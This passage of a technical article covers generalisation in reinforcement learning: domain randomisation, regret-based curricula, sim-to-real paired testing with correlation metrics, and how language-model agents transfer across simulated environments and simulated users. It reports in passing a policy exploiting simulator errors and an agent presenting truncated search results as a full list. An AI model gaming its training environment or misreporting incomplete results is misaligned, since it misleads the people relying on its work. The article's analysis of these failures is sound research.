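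Engineers can also use the rule to choose the training frequencies. If they know only that wet floors will make up between 10% and 40% of deliveries, they should simulate them 31% of the time. Wet floors can then be at most 0.40/0.31 ≈ 1.3 times as common in deployment as in training, and dry floors at most 0.90/0.69 ≈ 1.3 times. A policy that fails in 1% of simulated deliveries will therefore fail in at most about 1.3% of real ones, wherever in that range the share of wet floors falls.

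### Training across a wide range of conditions

Often the engineers know neither the frequencies nor the exact physics. The usual response is domain randomisation, which has four steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary. These are the ones that affect the return and that either change in deployment or are hard to measure, such as friction, payload and the delay between sensing and acting.
2. Set a range for each. If measured friction runs from 0.25 to 0.8, a range of 0.2 to 0.9 leaves some room for measurement error.
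3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter, run the episode and update the policy. Parameters that go together, such as low friction and poor light, need a joint draw, and those that change during a delivery need new draws along the way.
4. Test the policy on contexts held out from training, then adjust the ranges.

A policy's shortfall in a context is the best achievable return there minus the policy's own return. Suppose the simulator varies three parameters, each in ten bands, and draws all 1,000 combinations equally often. If the real warehouse matches one of them, that combination makes up 0.1% of training and 100% of deployment, so C = 1,000. If the average shortfall in the simulator is 0.01 percentage points, the frequency rule guarantees a real shortfall of at most 10 points. Doubling the range of all three parameters gives 8,000 combinations and raises the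 limit to 80 points. Real policies usually do far better than this worst case, because a policy that copes with one level of friction will normally cope with a similar one. Still, every parameter the engineers add or widen reduces the share of training spent on the conditions the robot will actually meet.

A second drawback depends on which parameters vary. Irpan and Song point out that varying a game's textures leaves the best action unchanged, whereas varying gravity or friction changes it. A memoryless policy that can't observe gravity or friction therefore has to compromise between environments.

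That compromise tends to be cautious. Suppose the robot must be able to stop within half a metre on every floor in its training range and can't tell the floors apart. If the lowest friction in the range is 0.25, the robot has to stay below 1.57 metres per second, even on a dry floor with friction of 0.8 that would allow 2.80. If the engineers extend the range to 0.1 as a precaution, although no floor in the warehouse is that slippery, the limit drops to 0.99 metres per second. A 200-metre delivery then takes 202 seconds instead of 128 and misses a three-minute deadline.

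A robot with memory can test its grip before speeding up, but it has to learn how in training. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* that an ordinary recurrent network learns this inefficiently. Its fixed-size memory has to hold information about the context, such as gravity or friction, along with everything else, and it may need most of an episode to infer that context. Their method adds a separate network that summarizes the context from only the last few observations and actions. This network learns by using its summary to predict the next observation, and the policy receives the summary as an input. On their benchmarks, this improved returns by up to 96.4% over agents with no information about the context.

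OpenAI's robot hand is a well-known early success of domain randomisation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how the company trained a recurrent policy entirely in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested orientations, while varying properties such as friction, masses and sensor noise. On the physical hand, the policy managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, while one trained without randomisation managed a median of zero. With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task, compared with about three years in an unvaried simulator.

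Faster simulators have since cut the time this takes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single graphics card. They randomised the robots' dynamics, used rough terrain and pushed the simulated robots at random. Faster simulation doesn't reduce the caution, however, because the caution comes from what the robot can't observe.

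If engineers can't train a policy in some environments, they may still be able to use its scores there to improve training. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used returns from validation environments to adjust the reward function, without training the policy on data from them. On new environments with altered mass, friction or gravity, this method matched or beat domain randomisation that did train on the validation environments, and both beat ordinary training. Once engineers tune anything on a validation environment, it no longer counts as held out, so they need a separate set of environments for the final test.

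### Between the training contexts and beyond them

A policy trained at friction 0.3 and 0.8 interpolates at 0.5 and extrapolates at 0.1. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses three sets of contexts, one for training, one for testing inside the training range and one for testing outside it. CoinRun's new levels came from the same generator as its training levels, so the scores in the table don't measure performance on kinds of levels the generator can't produce.

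With many factors, extrapolation is more common than it seems. Suppose there are eight independent factors and the simulator's range for each covers 90% of deliveries. All eight are within range on only 43% of deliveries (0.9⁸), so the policy must extrapolate in at least one factor on the other 57%.

Whether a new context lies outside the training range also depends on how the agent represents it. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of world model, which predict what an action will lead to, in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others. Each action had the same effect in every room. Models that received the agent's coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates were further outside the training range. Models that received the distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable, and models that received both fell in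 between. The experiment measured prediction errors, not returns, and Mesbah and Wu caution that distances suit this test unusually well. If the warehouse robot trains in a hall 60 metres long, a position 80 metres from the door is new to it, even though it has been one metre from a shelf before.

Knowledge of the physics can make up for missing contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context c₀ and calculate what would have happened in nearby ones. If an action led to the next state s′, their method adds an artificial example in which the context differs by Δc and the next state is

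s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

and it corrects the reward in the same way. The derivative comes from the equations of motion. For sufficiently smooth dynamics and rewards, Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to the square of Δc.

Suppose the motor accelerates a robot with a total mass of 50 kilograms at 1 metre per second squared. For a mass of 55 kilograms, the method predicts an acceleration of 0.90, and the true figure is 0.91. For 100 kilograms, it predicts zero, but the true figure is 0.5. Friction can cause a worse problem. While the wheels grip, slightly lower friction doesn't change the motion, so the derivative is zero and the artificial examples contain no skids.

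In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as domain randomisation over a small range around the training context, and usually much better than ordinary training. One exception was a running robot with a target speed, for which ordinary training did best at the highest targets. The method also requires the agent to observe the context, so it suits a robot with a scale better than one that has to infer friction from wheel slip. The version in these experiments also assumes deterministic transitions.

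### Choosing environments by regret

Instead of fixing the ranges in advance, engineers can let an algorithm choose environments while the policy trains. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues called this problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An algorithm that simply looks for environments where the policy scores badly will settle on impossible ones. They proposed to look for high regret instead:

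regret(π, c) = best achievable return in c − V(π, c)

In an invented example, the warehouse robot's memory-based policy succeeds 76% of the time on an oily floor, where a specialist succeeds 80% of the time, so the regret is 4 points. At the wet edge of the loading dock, the policy succeeds 85% of the time and a specialist 97%, so the regret is 12 points. An algorithm that selects the environment with the lowest score would choose the oily floor, where the policy has little left to learn, while one that selects the environment with the highest regret would choose the dock.

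In practice nobody knows the best achievable return, so Dennis and colleagues trained two agents alongside a generator of environments. The generator's reward was the second agent's return minus the first's, so it did best by proposing environments that the second agent could solve and the first could not. A simpler method, prioritised level replay, stores randomly generated levels and most often replays those where the agent's predictions of its own return were furthest off.

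Regret can also be misleading. More training can't solve the robot's problem at the dock, because the robot needs a new sensor to detect the wet floor. But a specialist trained only at the dock can act as if the floor is always wet, so the measured regret stays high and the algorithm keeps sending the robot back there.

A curriculum of this kind also makes training results an unreliable estimate of performance in deployment. Suppose the dock edge accounts for half of the training episodes but only 2% of real deliveries, and the robot succeeds 85% of the time there and 99% elsewhere. Its success rate would be 92% in training but 98.7% in deployment. The training rate can even fall while the policy improves, because the algorithm keeps choosing harder environments. Engineers could weight each result by its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training, but it is simpler to use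 a separate test set that the algorithm never influences. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on such methods, follows this practice by using Procgen's standard test.

The distorted frequencies can also affect the policy itself. If half of the training floors are slippery and the robot can't see which, it will learn to treat every floor as slippery until it detects that its wheels are gripping. That is too cautious for a warehouse where only 5% of floors are slippery. Ending the training with realistic frequencies would help correct this.

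### Exploring more within each environment

Engineers who can't add environments can still make better use of the ones they have. A policy that has learned an efficient route visits only the states along it, where an irrelevant feature may happen to predict the right action.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. In each of four training contexts, it starts on a different arm and the background has a different colour. Along the best routes, each colour goes with a single action, so the agent can succeed by learning which way to move for each colour. An agent trained in the ordinary way often failed when the colour was new. The grid also lets the agent move from the end of one arm to the next. An agent that explored all the arms in every context saw each colour paired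 with every action, so colour no longer predicted the action. This agent coped well with new colours.

Part of this benefit is unsurprising, because an agent that explores may reach the states where a test begins and learn what to do there. This doesn't explain the benefit with new background colours, which no action in training could have produced. In a separate experiment, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) compared the two cases by training agents from 40 starting states in a four-room grid and varying how long they kept trying random actions. More exploration hardly changed the training returns, but it raised returns both from new starting states that the agents could have reached in training and in room layouts that they could not.

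*Explore-Go* begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, chosen without regard to reward. The policy then takes over from where the agent is and trains only on what follows. This in effect gives each environment many starting points instead of one.

How the agent explores also affects how well it performs in new contexts. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, added random transitions to the training data of a standard algorithm. Results in new contexts improved slightly, but the algorithm's estimates of future return became less accurate because it had seen too little of what followed those transitions. Starting episodes with exploration improved results more and kept the estimates accurate, since the agent then tried to reach the goal from each new starting point. Most of these experiments involved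 reaching a goal, and they do not prove that accurate estimates caused the improvement.

The earlier CoinRun experiments offer some support. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on 500 levels, its results on new levels improved more than with any standard remedy for overfitting they tried. The random actions would have taken the agent off its usual path, but they did not test whether this caused the improvement.

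## Checking a simulator's results against real robots

Testing a policy on held-out contexts shows how it performs across the range of conditions a simulator can produce, but not whether the simulator is accurate, because the training and held-out contexts share its errors. Engineers can check accuracy with a paired test, running the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot and comparing the results. Unlike a classifier, this test detects a simulator's errors only if they change the outcome.

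### How to run a paired test

1. Choose several policies of differing quality, including some that are close together. If the simulator will later have to separate policies at 93% and 95%, a test with one good policy and one hopeless one won't show whether it can.
2. Match the starting conditions, so that each simulated run has a real counterpart with the same layout, payload, floor and camera position.
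3. Match the success criteria, including the moment at which success counts.
4. Run every policy in both settings.
5. Compare the results, first overall and then for each kind of context.

A simulator and a laboratory can easily use different success criteria. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) tested robot policies in a large collection of simulated indoor scenes and found that some policies reached the goal and then undid it before the episode ended. If the simulator records success as soon as the robot reaches the goal, but a person in the laboratory judges the final scene, the same behaviour gets different scores.

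Real runs are the main expense. If a policy's true success rate is 70%, an estimate from 20 deliveries has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To compare two such policies with a standard error of 5 points on the difference, engineers need about 170 deliveries for each.

Matched starting conditions also let engineers compare simulated and real runs pair by pair. Suppose a policy succeeds on 70% of runs both in simulation and on the real robot. If its simulated failures are unrelated to its real ones, the two outcomes will still agree on 58% of the starts. Agreement well above 58% is evidence that the simulator reproduces particular failures as well as the overall failure rate.

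### Three measures of agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) defines the three measures that most robot studies use. Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all N policies.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² )

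The Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so it measures only how closely the two rankings agree.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes account of how much each ranking error matters. If the two settings disagree about which of policies i and j is better, the violation for that pair is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, the real gap between them. If they agree, it is zero. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over the policies:

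MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and simulated rates of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.2. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.88, but the second policy scores best in simulation even though its real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than the first's. The first two policies each have a largest rank violation of 0.2 and the third has none, so MMRV is 0.4/3, or 0.13. The table compares this simulator with two others, tested on the same three policies.

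| Simulated rates | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Average error | Real loss from choosing the simulated winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.75, 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.80, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first simulator does better than the second on Pearson correlation and MMRV, but only the second leads to the right choice of policy. The third has perfect scores on all three standard measures, although every simulated rate is half the real one. Pearson correlation doesn't reflect this error because it stays the same when every simulated score is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same amount added to it. Engineers who want to know how well a policy will do also need the average error, and those who only want to choose the best policy should check the loss in the last column.

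### What the robot studies found

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues asked whether evaluation in simulation predicts real performance. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, such early work showed that developers should check a simulator by paired measurement rather than trust it because it looks realistic. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for testing policies trained on real data. They identified differences in appearance and robot control between simulation and reality as the main obstacles, and later studies adopted their MMRV metric.

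Most of the policies in the 2026 studies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They typically learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but a paired test works the same way for any finished policy.

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) came closest to the procedure above. They built a simulated copy of a tabletop from a short video and trained three policies on demonstrations from people steering the real robot. They then ran each policy in the copy and on the robot, with matched object positions and identical success criteria. The tasks were to put a block into a bowl and to put two pieces of fruit on a plate.

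In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. They compared four policies on three tasks at four levels of difficulty, from familiar conditions to new rooms with new objects. Their appendix lists 100 simulated demonstrations per task as training data for the simulated setting and 50 real ones for the real setting. The simulated and real scores therefore seem to come from separately trained policies, which would make this a test of training methods more than of finished policies.

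Kim and colleagues compared their simulated results with existing results from real robots. For picking up objects, they used scores from 752 real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that pools tests of robot policies from several sites. The objects and rooms in those trials differed from the simulated ones, and RoboArena gave partial credit for incomplete attempts.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with a learned world model that generates video. The model starts from a real RoboArena image and uses the policy's actions to generate the next camera images, which go back to the policy. The researchers generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, and a vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5 for task progress. With pass-or-fail scoring, a run would have counted as a policy failure whenever an object vanished from the generated video.

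*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three existing simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, on the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks. It varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording and the objects the robot had to handle.

| Study | Policies | Real trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 3, on two tasks | 15 per policy and task | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV 0 on both tasks |
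| Lu and colleagues | 4, at four levels of difficulty | 20 per policy, task and level | Pearson 0.91 |
| Kim and colleagues | Several, on picking | 752 from RoboArena | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (REALM) | 5, under four kinds of change | 5 per policy, task and kind of change | Pearson 0.785, Spearman 0.70, MMRV 0.03 |

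In tests by Sato and colleagues, the simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot trials on both tasks. Its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in five cases and equal to the real rates in the sixth. With 15 trials, a single trial changes the success rate by about 7 points, so the size of the error is uncertain, but five errors in the same direction suggest that the simulator does underestimate success rates.

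The 0.91 correlation in *WorldComposer* comes from averages over tasks, which hide large errors on individual tasks. In new rooms with new objects, a policy called SmolVLA averaged 41% success in simulation and 45% in reality. But it folded cloth successfully in 38% of simulated trials and 5% of real ones, and opened a microwave in 44% of simulated trials and 75% of real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the average, so someone buying a robot to fold cloth couldn't tell from the correlation that the simulator greatly overestimates success at that task.

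The comparison of three simulators had less favorable results than the other studies. REALM had the highest average Spearman correlation (0.70), followed by VLA-Arena (0.575) and SIMPLER (0.40). But REALM and VLA-Arena were equally useful for choosing the best of the five policies. Both ranked the same policy first under all four kinds of change, and that policy performed best on real robots under three of them.

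The simulators differed more in which changes did the most damage. For each policy, the study measures how far a change lowers the success rate below the rate under the least harmful change, then divides that drop by the gap between the policy's best and worst rates. A value of 1 marks the most harmful change and 0 the least. On the real robot, the averages were 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for layout, 0.24 for wording and 0.01 for appearance. REALM gave the same order, but VLA-Arena gave 1.00 for layout and 0.30 for unfamiliar objects. Developers who relied on VLA-Arena to plan their next round of training would probably have collected data on more layouts, although unfamiliar objects were the larger problem on the real robot.

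### Adapting the policies to the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the rendered images differ from its training images. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* addressed this by fine-tuning each policy on a few simulated demonstrations per task before testing it in the simulator. In REALM, this raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and lowered MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Some policies succeeded less often after fine-tuning, even though their results matched real results more closely.

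Ten demonstrations per task worked best of the amounts tried. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of which changes hurt performance most matched the real robots less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as a reworded instruction.

The gain needs confirmation in new trials on real robots, because the researchers identified the best amount of fine-tuning by comparing simulated results with real ones. Engineers are also testing the adapted policy rather than the original, so the simulated score is useful only if fine-tuning affects all the candidates in roughly the same way.

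### How a high correlation can mislead

With few policies, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would give a Pearson correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six, and a random ordering of five reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time. Sato and colleagues got the right order on two tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they used the same three kinds of policy in both.

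A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is easier to achieve when the policies tested vary widely in quality. Suppose a simulator's success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is about 0.98. If the real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to about 0.71 with the same simulator. Sato and colleagues trained one of their three policies from scratch to widen the range. This is a sensible way to check that a simulator can separate good policies from bad ones, but engineers choosing between the two best candidates need to know how well it separates policies that are nearly equal.

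The choice of test tasks also matters, because a simulator can be accurate on some tasks and not others. *DREAM* assumes rigid objects on an approximately static tabletop, and Sato and colleagues leave cloth, hinged objects and more complicated contact to future work. Kim and colleagues report their strongest correlation for picking up objects. Their correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors were also positive, but had wider error bars because there were fewer real trials. Jeon and colleagues warn that video models still don't reliably keep objects consistent over long tasks with sustained contact. A warehouse operator who tests the robot only in the dry aisles, where the simulator is accurate, could wrongly trust the simulator at the wet edge of the loading dock.

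The wording of an instruction can affect how two policies compare. In *MolmoSpaces*, one policy trailed its successor by 14 points under some phrasings, but came within a point of it when the instruction used phrases common in the training data. A paired test with a single phrasing would be weak evidence of how the two policies compare under another.

Too few trials can also make a good simulator look bad. Suppose a simulator is perfect, the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each policy gets 20 real trials. The real measurements then have errors of about 10 points, twice the spread in true success rates, and the expected correlation between simulated and real results is about 0.45. Engineers should report the uncertainty in the correlation, for example by repeatedly resampling the trials and recalculating it.

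An experiment in *RoboWorld* shows that a high correlation may reveal little about a particular environment. Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to look like spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels, disaster sites and other extreme places, then ran the policies there in the world model. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which the researchers take as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard scores come from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the robots in a spacecraft or a mine. The correlation could also be high because some of the eight policies are so much better than others that almost any reasonable test would rank them similarly. In that case, the correlation wouldn't show whether the world model simulates a mine faithfully or only an ordinary room that looks like one.

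### Why training in an accurate simulator can still fail

Sato and colleagues treat the correlation as support for using their simulator to produce training data. That use needs a separate argument, because a paired test covers only the policies tested. A policy trained in the simulator may learn to depend on the simulator's errors, which policies trained on real data had no chance to do.

Suppose the warehouse simulator lets the robot scrape along the shelving without damage. Ten policies that learned from human drivers all keep clear of the shelves, so the error doesn't affect them, and their simulated and real success rates match almost perfectly. Engineers then train a new policy by reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Scraping round corners saves a few seconds, so more deliveries arrive on time and training reinforces the behavior. The finished policy succeeds 99% of the time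 in simulation, but in the warehouse it jams against the first shelf upright. The paired test did not reveal the error because none of the original ten policies went near the shelves.

Picking the policy with the highest simulated score tends to overstate its performance, even without such a loophole. Suppose many candidate policies are equally good in reality, and their simulated success rates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top scorer of ten candidates will look about 4.6 points better than it is, and the top scorer of 1,000 about 9.7 points. Reinforcement learning in effect searches through far more than 1,000 policies.

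The evidence on training with simulated data is mixed, and most of it comes from imitation learning. Sato and colleagues used a motion planner to generate demonstrations in their simulator, trained two policies on up to 1,000 of them, and compared the results on the real robot with those from training on 100 human demonstrations. The simulated data did better in three of four cases, by one success in 15 trials each time. In the fourth, the fruit task with SmolVLA, the success rate was 6.7% with simulated data and 26.7% with human demonstrations, and using more than 500 simulated demonstrations didn't help. Yet the simulator had its highest correlation, 0.99, on the fruit task. A difference of one success against four is too small to prove much, but it shows that training can give poor results even when the correlation is near 1. The researchers say that the generated movements contained frequent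 wrist rotations and some redundant motion. These are faults in the demonstrations, so they would not show up in a test of how the simulator scores finished policies.

Lu and colleagues had more success. Policies trained on 50 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 33% of real trials in new rooms, the same as policies trained on 50 real ones. In trials with new objects, they succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 27% for policies trained on real demonstrations. Adding 50 simulated demonstrations from an exact copy of the room to the 50 real ones left success in new rooms at 33%. Adding 50 from altered copies, which work much like domain randomisation, raised it to 55%, so the most faithful simulation was not the most useful for training.

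In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot inside a learned video model. Policies did about equally well when trained on these demonstrations, on the same number of real ones, or on any mixture of the two.

In all three studies, a planner, a script or a person produced the demonstrations, and the policy copied them. No method searched freely for the highest simulated score, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where the incentive to exploit errors is much stronger. Even with a planner, Sato and colleagues discarded runs that succeeded in simulation if the robot bumped the object before grasping it, dragged it along the table or moved its joints too fast. Only about a third of the generated variations passed all the checks.

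Engineers can test transfer by saving copies of the policy at intervals during training and running each copy both in the simulator and on the real robot. Suppose the simulated success rate rises from 70% to 85%, 95% and 99%, while the real rate goes from 68% to 80%, 82% and then 74%. The last stretch of training made the robot worse at the real task, so the third copy is the one to deploy. The engineers should then look at what the fourth copy does differently, because the simulator is probably inaccurate there. If real trials are too expensive to repeat this often, a second simulator with a different physics engine is a cheaper first check, since a behavior that depends on one engine's errors is less likely to work in another.

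## Judging the training environments of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a command that cancels an order, and reading what they return. Developers usually freeze its weights before release, which makes it a fixed policy, and its memory is the conversation so far. They train and test it in software that simulates offices, shops and websites, and they need to know whether the results will hold in real ones.

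### The parts of the environment

The environment of a language-model agent has up to five parts: the tools, the data they act on (files, websites or a database), a list of tasks, a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded, and often a simulated user. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has all five. It contains 165 tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's policy and uses tools to change a database. The grader passes the run if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given the customer the required information.

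Any of these parts can be unrepresentative while the others are accurate. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from the training-environment company Surge AI, describes a simulated computer-parts retailer whose search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When asked for all of a product's orders in November, the model GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to the 18th, and reported them as the full list. An environment whose search tool always returned everything would not have exposed this fault, however realistic its customers and tasks were.

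### Training in one environment and testing in the others

Most tests of trained agents use new tasks in the environment where the agent trained. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the improvement carries over to other environments. It uses five environments: WebShop (a shopping site), SearchQA (questions to answer with a search engine), TextCraft (a text game about crafting items), AlfWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (a grid world). The researchers trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, then tested each trained agent in all five. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts per task. The table shows the changes for the 7B model.

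| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Largest drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (AlfWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (AlfWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | None |
| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by 41 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points in other environments. For the 3B model, the averages were 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer was usually positive (15 of the 7B model's 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose) but small compared with the gain in the training environment.

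Transfer to new tasks within the same environment was much stronger. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Testing on held-out tasks, as most benchmarks do, therefore shows how well an agent handles new requests with familiar tools, but little about how it will do once a customer connects it to different tools.

Transfer depended on what the two environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. AlfWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to. Both accept only exactly worded actions and give little feedback. AlfWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action.

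Training on BabyAI did the most harm, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which lets an agent succeed without working out for itself which actions are valid. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 (while cutting its AlfWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5). If an environment's effect can reverse between two sizes of the same model, developers can't assume that it will be the same for a much larger one. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the pattern is a better guide than the exact figures.

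Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 86.3 on WebShop, down from 86.5 before the TextCraft training. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only on TextCraft. Training in all five environments in sequence gave about the same final results as training on a random mixture of their tasks, although scores on AlfWorld and SearchQA sometimes fell during the sequence.

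The five-environment experiments hold no environment out of training, so their results can't show whether varied training helps in a new one. The two-stage experiments are more informative, because each trains on two environments and holds out the other three. Training on WebShop and then a second environment raised the TextCraft score by 10 to 16 points. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. So an extra training environment can improve or worsen an agent's results in unfamiliar settings, and developers have to test which it does.

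### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are cheap and can be run as often as needed, which makes them attractive for both testing and training. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 real people, who covered all 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. They then ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, on the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

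To summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people, they built the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives out information, how it handles uncertainty and clarification, and how it reacts to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of messages that are polite. If a measure has the value M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

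100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the difference between the two rates in each band, and subtracted the weighted average difference from 100. The sixth score compares the ratings that simulated users and people gave the agent afterwards. To find out what score a perfect simulator could be expected to get, they also compared the three groups of people with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator.

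| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success by difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two-thirds of the gap in the index comes from communication style and ratings. Developers who never ask the simulated user for a rating can ignore the ratings score. For those who want only a success rate, the fifth score matters most, and on it DeepSeek-V3.1 came within four points of people. The index is therefore a poor basis for choosing a simulator unless developers also look at its component scores.

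Most of the simulators' errors made the agent's job easier. Simulated users were more polite and more uniform than people, supplied order numbers and other details before the agent asked, and tended to try another approach when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded less often with four models built to imitate users or human behaviour than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. A better prompt did not solve the problem either. When the researchers described the observed differences to GPT-5-mini and asked it to behave more like a person, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a trial of 50 tasks.

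Part of the gap in success may come from the people, who were playing a role. To pass, the final database had to match the one that would result if they played it exactly. If a participant forgot to request the second of two changes, the agent would have failed even if it did everything asked of it. Real customers have no script, so some of these failures would not count as failures in actual use.

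*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. The study used an older agent, GPT-4o, and 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated user. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

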